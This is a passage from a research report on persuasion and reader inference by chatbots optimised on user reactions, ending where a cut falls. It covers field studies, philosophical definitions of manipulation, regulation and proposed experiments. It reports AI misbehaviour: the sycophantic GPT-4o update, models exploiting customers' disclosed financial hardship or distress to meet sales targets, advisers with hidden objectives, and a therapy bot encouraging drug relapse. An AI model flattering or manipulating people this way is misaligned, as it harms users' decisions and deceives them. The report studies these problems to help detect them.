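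A newer field test, *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026), used text written by language models. It advertised a travel article to women, men, young adults and older adults in the UK, and split each group between five versions of the ad. One had only a picture, one added text for a general audience, and three added text tailored to the group through its style, its themes or the parts of the article it emphasised.

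Tailoring did not consistently increase engagement, meaning likes, shares, comments and saves. Among women, 25% to 27% of those who saw a tailored version engaged with it, compared with 21% for the general text and 26% for the picture alone. Among older adults, 14% engaged with a style meant to suit them, compared with 19% for the general text. Each version reached only about 480 to 820 people, so the margin of error on a difference is roughly five points. El Fraihi and colleagues warn that these are not causal estimates of the text's effect, because Meta was still choosing who saw each version.

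They then examined that choice directly by running the ads with no restrictions on age or sex. When an ad had only a picture, 62.7% of the people it reached were men. Adding text in a style meant for women lowered this to 54.4%, and adding text in a style meant for men raised it to 64.2%. The difference of nearly ten points between the two texts is better evidence than either comparison with the picture, because adding any text might affect delivery. Tailoring could also reduce the intended group's share of the audience. People aged 55 and over made up 14.1% of the audience for the picture alone, but about 8% when the text used a style or themes meant for them.

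A model trained on clicks could raise its score by writing texts that the platform shows to people who click more often. It would not need to persuade anyone or have any information about an individual reader.

Chatbots respond to whoever writes to them, without such an auction, so a company that randomly assigns people to two models starts with comparable groups. The groups can still end up different if the company counts only the people who leave a rating or keep using the product.

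### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from its evaluations and A/B tests.

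The update combined several changes, including new uses of readers' feedback, changes to memory and more recent training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had probably added to the problem, since readers sometimes prefer agreeable responses. Memory had increased sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

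The question about memory is partly about reader inference. If the model was using stored notes to work out what each person wanted to hear, people with memory switched off should have received less sycophantic responses. Memory should have made little difference if the model had become more flattering to everyone. OpenAI's account doesn't report this comparison, and it wouldn't detect inference within a single conversation.

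The rollback doesn't show which changes mattered either, because it removed them all at once. To find out, OpenAI would have had to test every combination of the changes switched on or off, which means eight versions for three changes.

The ratings also don't show how responses affected readers. A thumbs-up for a response that endorses a user's anger could come from a user who was already that angry or from one the response made angrier.

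OpenAI has since scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, according to its system card for GPT-5 (August 2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These figures show that the model's responses improved, but not whether the earlier responses had changed anyone's opinions.

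### Bots that share a person's history

Outside researchers have found ways to isolate an effect in a live system without the company's help. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) asked whether YouTube leads people to partisan videos or whether people would watch such videos anyway. They had automated accounts replay the viewing histories of 125 real accounts, most of them belonging to heavy viewers of far-right content.

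For each real person's viewing history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one always taking the top video in the sidebar, one picking at random from the sidebar and one picking at random from the homepage. The difference between the first bot and the others estimates how far the person's choices departed from what YouTube would have recommended.

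On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that followed the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the viewing habits of a moderate person. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

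This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 did not push passive viewers towards the extremes. It is weaker evidence about how people came to have their preferences, because the real histories may already reflect earlier recommendations. The bots also can't be persuaded, so a video that would have radicalised a person has no effect on what a bot does next.

Researchers could adapt the method to chatbots to study reader inference. They could replay different people's donated histories on separate accounts, then ask the same new question from each account. If the responses differed more than those from accounts with identical histories, that would show the chatbot was tailoring its responses. Researchers could also count how many neutral conversations it takes for the differences to disappear.

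Replaying a conversation is harder than replaying a list of videos, though, because a person's second message usually responds to what the chatbot wrote first. If the chatbot responds differently in the replay, the recorded message may no longer make sense. Using only the first message of each conversation would avoid this but leave out much of what the person revealed. The method also could not detect persuasion, because the bots that replay the messages have no opinions to change.

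### Moving the first search result

To see whether a system changes what people do, researchers have to intervene on real people. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this in *An engine not a camera* with a browser extension that rearranged search results before people saw them. They wanted to measure the performative power of search engines, meaning how much a company can change what its users do. The top result gets many clicks partly because it matches what the person wants and partly because it comes first, and moving it separates these two effects.

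For each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, then displayed it in one of several arrangements, chosen at random. It might swap the first result with the second or third, hide the ads and shopping boxes, or leave the page unchanged. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. The researchers discarded data from each person's first four days, when they might still have been thinking about the experiment.

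Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it to second. People were searching for the same kinds of things in both cases, so the change in position caused the 19-percentage-point drop. In third place, its share was 27 points lower than in first. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, but Google's own choice got more clicks there than the others did. Clicks therefore depended both on how well the result matched the search and on where it appeared.

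Google could rearrange its pages in many other ways, so 19 points is only a lower bound on its performative power. Hardt and colleagues had earlier used published data on search ads to estimate that the first ad slot had a 21% advantage over the second. In the browser experiment, the same result got 79% more clicks in first place than in second ($43/24 = 1.79$), although ordinary results may differ from ads. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample doesn't represent all Google users. However, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a move of two places.

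The calculation assumes that changing one search doesn't affect what the person does in the next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the same condition for lower bounds of this kind. The assumption is plausible for small changes to search results, which participants in a pilot did not seem to notice. It would fail in a chatbot conversation, where each response affects the reader's next message. Researchers would then have to randomise by conversation or by person, and would get far fewer independent observations from the same number of participants.

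A chatbot also gives one response, so there is no list to reorder. An extension could instead show a response from the same chatbot without access to memory, or one from a different model. Comparing clicks or ratings would show the effect on the score, but researchers would still need to ask people what they thought. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) shows that this is technically possible. Its extension intercepted posts on the social network X, sent them to a server for scoring, put them back in a new order and inserted short surveys among them.

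In a chatbot version of the search experiment, researchers could measure persuasion directly by asking for the reader's opinion before and after a conversation. Asking beforehand might make people more careful or more stubborn, so researchers should ask some participants only afterwards. Privacy would be harder to protect because researchers would need to know at least the topic of a conversation to choose which opinion to ask about, whereas the search experiment never stored what people searched for.

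## When tailoring a response becomes manipulation

An experiment can show that a response depended on who the reader was, or that it changed the reader's mind, but neither finding settles whether the response was manipulative. Most people regard manipulation as a suspect way to influence someone, but philosophers disagree about what it is. Three cases help to compare their definitions.

- **The tutor.** A maths tutor notices that a pupil gives up after an early mistake. She starts each lesson with a problem he can solve, and explains fractions through the cooking he enjoys.
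- **The agreeable chatbot.** A chatbot guesses from the wording of a question that the reader supports a policy, and agrees.
- **The fundraiser.** A chatbot collects money for a hospice. A man mentions that he seldom visited his father before he died, and the chatbot infers that he feels guilty. It writes that a gift would make up for the missed visits.

All three involve inference about the person. The tutor and the fundraiser also use what they infer to change that person. If the tutor does nothing wrong, targeted persuasion isn't manipulation merely because it is targeted.

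### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. People can't allow for an attempt to sway them that they don't know about, so they partly lose control of the decision.

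Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, drops the requirement of secrecy and defines manipulation as careless influence. On this definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method without regard to whether it shows the person any reasons there may be for it. We can test for this by asking whether the influencer would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. By this test, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride is being manipulative if he would have used any line that sold the car.

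*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) looks at the response itself and divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide. Both definitions cover responses that *reinforce* a belief as well as those that change one, so the paper uses "persuasion" more broadly than this report does.

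*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to people, also considers whose interests the influence serves. It defines manipulation as steering people mainly towards the goals of the system or its designer, rather than towards what they would want on reflection.

| Definition | Tutor | Agreeable chatbot | Fundraiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No. She works around a weakness instead of exploiting it | Only if the hidden guess affects a decision, such as whether to come back | Yes, unless the man notices what the chatbot is doing |
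| Klenk | No, if she chose cooking because it makes the reasoning clear | Yes, if any pleasing response would have done | Yes, even if he notices |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | No. This is rational persuasion fitted to the listener | Depends on whether the response gives sound reasons or misrepresents the evidence | Yes. Guilt about his father is no evidence about the hospice |
| *Responsible Personalisation* | No. She serves the pupil's own goals | Yes, if it serves the company's ratings more than the reader's wish for a good answer | Probably, unless he would want to give on reflection |

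The definitions mostly agree about the tutor and the fundraiser. El-Sayed and colleagues even treat some tailoring as a duty, since arguing in a language the listener doesn't speak isn't rational persuasion. They find little harm in personalisation itself. Telling someone with a history of burnout why they should take a break is good advice, and using fear on someone prone to anxiety is manipulation, although both use knowledge of the person.

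They differ on the agreeable chatbot because it may not change any opinion. It does, however, get a thumbs-up or another visit from the reader. If we count that as the behaviour the chatbot is trying to produce, even a model that only makes guesses about the reader can be manipulative.

By Klenk's definition, training a model only on outcomes is careless even when the model learns to give good reasons. Suppose 60% of readers would give a thumbs-up to a response with good reasons and 65% to a flattering one. A developer who rewards only thumbs-ups will train the model to flatter. If the percentages were reversed, the model would learn to give reasons, but only because reasons scored better. Training this way is careless whether the score comes from persuasion or from reader inference. To avoid being careless, the developer would have to reward good reasons directly, in this example by more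 than the five percentage points that flattery gains.

This makes the definition so broad that it would also cover a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups that clearly explains how to descale a kettle. Klenk accepts that a great many commercial exchanges count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation needn't be wrong. For instance, parents often get young children to do things without showing them the reasons. On this view, calling a model manipulative describes how the developer chose its responses, and we still have to decide whether those responses do any harm.

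### Turning a customer's troubles into a sales pitch

Something close to the fundraiser example already happens when a company gives a chatbot a sales target. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models as customer assistants in 540 everyday two-option decisions. They first recorded which option a model recommended without a target, then told it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a target, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

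The customer's message either disclosed a difficulty, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now", or stated the opposite. The researchers then counted how often the reply used that statement as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. If $e$ is that rate, the extra exploitation of people in difficulty is

$$(e_{\text{target, difficulty}} - e_{\text{no target, difficulty}}) - (e_{\text{target, opposite}} - e_{\text{no target, opposite}}).$$

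For nine openly available models, the figure was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to know a lot. When the instructions also promised the model 100 points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared, the figures for money worries and distress rose to 15.8 and 11.6 percentage points.

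Twelve of the 15 models pushed the company's option by using distress or money worries that users had disclosed. But GPT-6.1-sol promoted that option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instructions, and GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less often than their opposite, so developers can evidently train models that don't use disclosures this way.

The customers stated the weakness, so these models didn't have to infer it. The customers were also fictional, so the results don't show that anyone would have taken the voucher. The replies can still count as manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a response be likely to convince. If manipulation has to succeed, as Susser and colleagues hold, we would need to know what real customers did.

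The study also shows why a reply's wording is not enough to identify manipulation. In 4,226 cases, swapping the customer's statement for its opposite changed whether the same reply counted as exploitative. A classifier that saw only the reply did no better than chance on these cases, while one that also saw the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time. People found the judgement hard too, as two annotators agreed less about whether a reply exploited the customer than about whether it promoted the company's option (0.69 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

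### "It didn't change anyone's mind"

A company could defend the agreeable chatbot by pointing out that it has not changed its readers' beliefs. If readers have lost nothing, they seem to have no grounds for complaint.

The usual reply is that confirming a harmful plan can do damage without changing anyone's mind. The obvious example is Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot, which encouraged people to return to drugs. But a defender can still ask what damage the encouragement did if these people would have returned to drugs anyway.

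The measured effect of a tailored response depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot that they intend to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Eighty would stop if the chatbot said nothing, the same 80 would stop if it agreed with them, and only 50 would stop if it warned them. Agreement has no effect compared with silence, but it leaves 30 more people without their medicine than a warning would. A trial whose control group received no response would not detect this difference.

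The right comparison depends on what the chatbot owed these people, which is a moral question. A stranger who overhears the plan on a bus may owe them nothing. A chatbot that people consult about their health is more like a pharmacist, who would be at fault for agreeing with the plan. "No change" may also be factually wrong, since affirmation left people surer that they were in the right in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

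The defence holds when an honest response would not have helped the reader more. Praising a film the reader loved does them no harm, and neither does agreeing with them when they are right. When the defence fails, the wrong may be negligence rather than manipulation. It becomes manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if the chatbot also misrepresents the risks or exploits the reader's wish to hear good news.

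### "It only gave reasons"

A different defence of the persuader in the example of the 100 readers is that it gave people arguments and left them free to disagree, which is how we expect to influence each other in a democracy. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the common view in medical ethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it appeals to a person's capacity to reason.

This defence doesn't cover false reasons, because an argument full of invented statistics only looks like an appeal to reason. Hackenburg and colleagues' trials showed how easily a fact-filled argument can include false reasons without readers noticing.

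Selective reasons are harder to judge, because every sentence may be true. A plan to close a city centre to cars, for example, would make the streets safer and bring in more shoppers, but it would also delay deliveries and take parking away from disabled residents. A chatbot that supports the plan tells a shopkeeper about the extra shoppers but not the delayed deliveries. It tells a parent whose son uses a wheelchair about the safer streets but not the lost parking. Each of them hears a sound reason but not the fact most likely to change their mind.

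Here, reader inference makes persuasion worse. Critics could point out what a one-sided leaflet left out if everyone received the same one, but they may never see the omissions when each reader gets a different selection. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the techniques that can make a model more persuasive.

We don't usually call lawyers or charity canvassers manipulators when they leave things out, but their listeners know that they represent one side. People often consult a chatbot as they would an adviser, and the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials had instructions to hide their aim. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. On that view, the behaviour of human advocates wouldn't excuse a chatbot anyway.

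Even a complete and honest argument can have bad results. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. They would call this an *outcome harm*, as opposed to a *process harm*, which comes from the way someone is persuaded. Giving good reasons protects people only from process harms.

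### "It gave people what they wanted"

Tailoring can also look like respect, because a model that learns what a person prefers treats them as an individual rather than an average. But the person may never have agreed to the inferences this requires. For example, users had not asked for most of the ChatGPT memory notes that Dash and colleagues examined.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked people how they felt about such inferences. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users loaded their chat histories into a tool that inferred things about them that they had never stated, sorted into categories such as personality, relationships and goals. Most participants rated 12 inferences. They chose half of them, and the tool added those it ranked as most sensitive among the rest. This produced 215 ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

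Participants were more curious than upset, with an average comfort of 4.0. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. What bothered them most was the combination of intrusion and surprise:

| How participants rated the conclusion | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

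Participants considered 166 of the conclusions accurate, but they didn't think 23 of these were worth the system having. One person, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to store anything about family. Others objected when the tool wrongly treated a task as a fact about them. For instance, one participant had once brainstormed ideas for a course, and the tool inferred an interest in acting.

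The largest differences depended on who would use a conclusion, and for what.

| Use of the conclusion | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| The AI company improves future conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers choose relevant ads | 2.58 |
| Outside tools take actions for the person | 2.34 |

Several participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company and accepted the bargain, but they saw advertisers as outsiders. Some feared advertisers would exploit things like health problems. The tutor's pupil has made a similar bargain, since he expects her to notice what he finds difficult and use it to teach him. The man talking to the fundraiser has not agreed to have his grief used to raise money.

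The ratings give only limited support to outcome-optimised chatbots, even when the AI company itself uses the inferences. Participants considered whether the company could use inferences to improve conversations, not to win their approval or change their opinions. A company that shows ads based on conversations, as Monteiro and colleagues note OpenAI has begun to do, is both the partner participants trusted and the advertiser they distrusted. The sample was small, American and very familiar with AI. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, so we don't know whether ChatGPT would have made them.

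Consent wouldn't fully repair the argument from respect, because the system can shape people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) defends personalisation but admits that a system might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering", because the company's aims come to look like the user's own wishes. Evidence that a model satisfies its readers can't rule this out, for the same reason that a predictor's low error doesn't show whether it learned to predict outcomes or steered them.

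Giving people what they prefer in the moment also doesn't always respect them. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good may enjoy hearing "yes", but they asked because they wanted to know whether it is.

### "It hid nothing"

If secrecy is what makes influence manipulative, companies have an easy remedy. They can tell readers that a response draws on their history and was written to persuade them. (The researchers behind the Reddit experiment gave posters no such notice, which was one of the main objections to it.)

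Klenk argues that manipulation can happen openly. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a worker wants to keep a rival, a recovering alcoholic, from getting a promotion. He drinks in front of her and offers her drinks, without hiding why, until she relapses. In another, an expert in online advertising sees more and more ads for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

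A defender of the secrecy account can answer that these people have kept control of their decisions. On this view, someone who sees the pressure and could resist it has given in to a bad reason, while someone who couldn't resist it has been coerced. This answer works better for the ads than for the drinks. The worker's plan exploits a weakness that his rival can't simply decide not to have, so it seems odd to say that the plan stops being manipulative because he admits to it.

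Klenk also points out that requiring manipulation to be hidden has an awkward implication. An act would stop counting as manipulation once the victim noticed it, so governments would have a reason to teach people to spot manipulation instead of restraining those who practise it.

The experimental evidence is thin. According to Jiang and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. This raised the odds that people would choose the worse option five- to eightfold, though participants still rated the advisers as helpful. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports that in research of this kind, a hidden incentive alone worked nearly as well as explicit psychological strategies. So an adviser can mislead people badly without sophisticated techniques, but these results don't show that people would have resisted an adviser that disclosed its aim. A small heart-rate study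 by Wei and colleagues weakly suggests that disclosure may not make people harder to persuade.

Disclosure is still worth having because it lets people refuse and lets outsiders check what a company is doing. The man talking to the fundraising chatbot would be better off knowing that it had detected his guilt. But telling him would not make his guilt a reason to support the hospice.

### What the rules restrict

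Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules without settling these disputes. Their rules restrict different mechanisms, so what an investigator would have to find out depends on the rule.

| Rule | Mechanism it mainly addresses | Evidence an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulative techniques | Persuasion | People decided differently, with significant harm done or likely |
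| EU AI Act, exploited vulnerabilities | Targeted persuasion | The system exploited a listed vulnerability and distorted behaviour, with significant harm done or likely |
| EU rules on political advertising | Use of personal data, including inferred traits | Records of the data used and the consent given |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines | Both, including sycophancy | Responses together with what the model knew about the reader |

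Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

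Neither ban covers an agreeable chatbot that leaves people's decisions unchanged, however bad those decisions are. The fundraiser is probably not covered either, because grief is not on the list of vulnerabilities and a modest gift to a hospice is hardly significant harm. A chatbot that used a pensioner's confusion to take her savings would be a much clearer case of a banned practice.

The bans apply to systems whose effect is to distort behaviour, even if that was not their objective. This matters for outcome-optimised models, which may learn a technique that no employee chose. The word "purposefully" in the ban on manipulative techniques could still cause disputes about such models, but it doesn't appear in the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

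The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, restricts the use of personal data. Advertisers may use such data to target political ads online only if they collected it from the person and the person explicitly consented to this use. They may never use profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or political opinions. These rules apply without proof that an ad changed a vote. But the regulation would allow a misleading ad that went to everyone. It also covers only advertising, so it wouldn't normally apply when someone asks a chatbot about a policy and the chatbot fits its answer to their guessed opinion.

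The companies' own guidelines cover more of what happens in ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude not to use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also warns against flattery and against encouraging engagement that isn't in the person's interest. These passages would count against the fundraiser and the agreeable chatbot, but not the tutor.

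The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own or be sycophantic. It permitted persuasive political writing for a broad audience but prohibited exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group. However, the trials with tailored political messages suggest that a good general argument, which the Spec permitted, has most of the persuasive effect.

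Guidelines like these depend on judgement, which Anthropic acknowledges adapts to new situations better than fixed rules do but is less predictable and harder to evaluate. A rule about data is easier to check, but it can't distinguish the tutor from the fundraiser, since both use personal information they have inferred. Training can also produce a model that doesn't follow its guidelines. The Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

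Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. The researchers' classifiers could often detect exploitation, but when the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, they could hardly distinguish a company's sales push from the model's own. A register would make that distinction possible for goals written into a prompt. For an outcome-optimised model, it would also have to list the reactions that the developer rewarded in training, because the model's instructions might not mention them.

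## Experiments that would tell the two mechanisms apart

In the example of the 100 readers, where 60 support a policy and 40 oppose it, the guesser gets 90 thumbs-ups by agreeing with the views it infers, and the persuader also gets 90 by converting 30 opponents. To find out which of the two a chatbot resembles, an experimenter has to measure more than ratings, or change what the chatbot knows about its readers.

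### Asking for opinions before and after

The experimenter asks each reader for an opinion, shows them the model's response and asks again. A control group is also asked twice but reads something unrelated in between. Thirty of the persuader's readers change their view, and none of the guesser's readers do.

The control group matters because people often change their answers for no good reason. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) asked people the same political questions twice in one survey, and some of them read new information in between. About 30% of the second answers differed from the first. If ten of the 100 readers would have changed their answer anyway, then without a control group the guesser would seem to have changed ten minds.

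Asking people whether they have changed their minds doesn't solve this. When people's answers in those surveys had changed, they reported no change half of the time and a change in the wrong direction 11% of the time.

If the model may take either side, shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out in the average. The experimenter can instead count how many readers move towards the side taken in the response they read. To get a comparable figure for the control group, the experimenter can have the model write a response for each of those readers too, and store it without showing it to them.

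Asking for an opinion beforehand may also alter the result, since people may stick to an answer they have just given. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found little or no such distortion in six studies. Jordan and colleagues checked this with 13,163 people and six experiments, some of which were also in the first paper. Effects were about 20% smaller on average when they asked beforehand (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). A loss of that size would make the persuader's 30 converts look like 24. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't help. An experimenter can estimate the loss by asking some participants for their opinion only afterwards.

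### Hiding the reader from the model

In this experiment, the model answers a random half of the readers without any information about them. The experimenter switches off its memory, removes any profile and words the question neutrally. The guesser's best strategy is then to say "yes" to everyone, so it falls from 90 thumbs-ups to 60. The persuader already argues "yes" to everyone, so it stays at 90.

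The question is the hardest part to neutralise. The rewriting method of Jin and colleagues works for a cue like spelling, but removing the hostility from "Why should I pay for this policy?" would make it a different question. The experimenter could give every reader the same prepared question, but would then learn little about the questions people write themselves.

A fall in approval could also have other causes. Without notes that mention a reader's nut allergy, the model may suggest a recipe with almonds, which the reader will dislike, even though the notes had not helped the model guess or change an opinion. A model that always had notes during training may also write worse without them. Giving it irrelevant notes of the usual length would help rule out this second cause.

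### Giving readers somebody else's response

In a *swap test*, the model writes a response for each reader, and the experimenter then shuffles the responses among the readers at random. This breaks the link between each text and the person it was written for, but it can't lower the quality of the writing, because the readers as a group still receive the same texts.

The guesser writes "yes" to 54 supporters and 4 opponents, and "no" to the other 42 readers. After the shuffle, each reader has a 58% chance of getting a "yes", whatever they think. The expected number of thumbs-ups is

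$$60 \times 0.58 + 40 \times 0.42 = 34.8 + 16.8 = 51.6,$$

or about 52. The persuader's responses are all the same, so shuffling them changes nothing and it still gets 90.

The next table adds two harder cases. The first is the mixed model from the earlier example, which guesses with 80% accuracy and converts half of the readers it misjudges. The second is a targeted persuader, which argues "yes" to everyone but fits the argument to the person. Suppose this persuader converts 30 opponents with fitted arguments, 15 with its best general argument and 10 with arguments fitted to someone else.

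| Model | Thumbs-ups normally | Reader hidden | Responses shuffled | Views changed normally | Views changed after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 90 | 60 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuader | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Mixed model | 90 | 80 | 76 | 10 | 24 |
| Targeted persuader | 90 | 75 | 70 | 30 | 10 |

The last two models both lose approval when the experimenter hides the reader or shuffles the responses, so thumbs-ups alone would not separate them, but readers' opinions do. Shuffling makes the targeted persuader less persuasive, because its arguments reach the wrong people. It makes the mixed model more persuasive, because many more readers get a forceful argument against their own view. A swap test can therefore reveal an ability to persuade that a model rarely uses while it is guessing well.

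The size of the fall depends on how the experimenter chooses the other reader. Caffier and colleagues, whose donation experiments come closest to a swap test, used opposite audiences rather than random ones. If every reader got a response that the guesser had written for someone with the opposite view, the guesser would please only 6 supporters and 4 opponents, and its score would fall to 10, compared with 52 under a random swap. An opposite swap is more likely to detect that fit matters, but a random one gives a better idea of how much.

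Part of any fall in thumbs-ups comes from giving readers responses meant for someone else. Shuffling takes the guesser from 90 thumbs-ups to 52, but it would get 60 with no information about its readers. Only 30 of the 38 it loses are therefore thumbs-ups it gained by knowing them. It loses the other 8 by saying "no" to people who would have liked a "yes". Shuffled responses can also fail for trivial reasons, such as answering a different question or using the wrong name, so the experimenter should remove names and shuffle only among readers who asked much the same thing.

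Showing each reader both versions saves money, but the first response can affect the reaction to the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that pooling the two rounds gives the right average effect only if this carryover is equal, on average, in both orders. The carryover is unequal for the targeted persuader. Readers who get the fitted argument first give 90 thumbs-ups, and if the readers it persuaded stay persuaded, they give 90 again after the wrong argument. Readers who get the wrong argument first give 70 and then 90. Pooling gives an average of 90 for fitted arguments and 80 for wrong ones, a difference of 10 when the true difference is 20.

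Developers can run a rough version of this experiment without readers by shuffling stored responses and scoring them with their reward model. A large drop in the score would show that the reward depends on fit, but only a test with people can show whether the fitted responses change anyone's mind. The AI Security Institute's talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* likewise calls randomised trials with people the gold standard for measuring influence.

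### One trial with four arms

These tests are more informative together. A single trial could randomly assign people to four groups:

- **Neutral:** an exchange on an unrelated subject, with no attempt to persuade.
- **Generic:** the best single response for everyone.
- **Matched:** the response the model wrote for this reader.
- **Swapped:** a response it wrote for another reader, picked at random.

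Every participant states an opinion before and after, and everyone outside the neutral group also rates the response. Each comparison between groups estimates a different quantity.

| Comparison | Difference in opinions | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Generic minus neutral | Persuasion that needs no knowledge of the reader | None, because the neutral group has no comparable response to rate |
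| Matched minus generic | Targeted persuasion | What knowing the reader adds to the score |
| Generic minus swapped | Persuasion lost by addressing the wrong person | Approval lost by addressing the wrong person |
| Matched minus swapped | The two effects above together | The two effects above together |

With the guesser, opinions don't differ between groups, and the matched group gives 30 more thumbs-ups per 100 readers than the generic group. With the persuader, the matched, generic and swapped responses are all the same. The only difference is between those three groups and the neutral one, where 30 fewer readers change their minds.

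The comparison between matched and generic responses is easy to bias. If the researchers draw 12 candidates for each reader and pick the one with the highest predicted score, but use a first draft as the generic response, the matched group may do better only because of the extra selection. The researchers should search just as long for the generic response, picking the text with the highest average predicted score across many readers. They should also deliver the responses themselves rather than through an advertising platform, which would choose a different audience for each one.

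So far, the trial describes one model. To find out what training on outcomes *added*, the researchers would run it with the model both before and after that training. This takes seven groups, since both versions can share the neutral one. The change in general persuasion is the difference between the two generic groups. The change in targeted persuasion is

$$(\text{matched} - \text{generic})_{\text{after}} - (\text{matched} - \text{generic})_{\text{before}}.$$

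Further training can change a model even if it learns nothing from readers' reactions. A stricter comparison would therefore replace the earlier version with a copy trained for the same time on the same responses, but with the reactions shuffled among them so that only the link between response and reaction differs.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran part of this design when they randomised both whether a reward model was used and whether it saw a profile of the reader. They had no swapped group, and they assigned the side each model argued.

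### When the response is a conversation

These experiments are simplest with a single response. In a conversation, the reader reveals more about themselves with each message, even if their profile is hidden. A second model could pass on the reader's messages in neutral language, but the chatbot can't answer properly without the reader's objections, and those reveal the reader's opinion.

Swapping whole conversations has the same problem as replaying them from bot accounts, because the stored messages stop making sense once the reader replies differently.

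A better option is to give the chatbot another person's profile or memory and then have it talk with the actual reader, so its replies still make sense. The wrong information should matter less as the reader's own messages correct it. Researchers could stop some conversations after one turn, some after three and some after ten to see how quickly the chatbot recovers. If it recovers within two turns, a trial that only removes profiles will badly underestimate how much the chatbot relies on reader inference.

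False notes can also lead the model to make obvious mistakes, such as asking about a daughter the reader doesn't have. These mistakes would lower trust for reasons that have little to do with ordinary inference. Notes limited to opinions and preferences are less likely to cause them.

### How many people it takes

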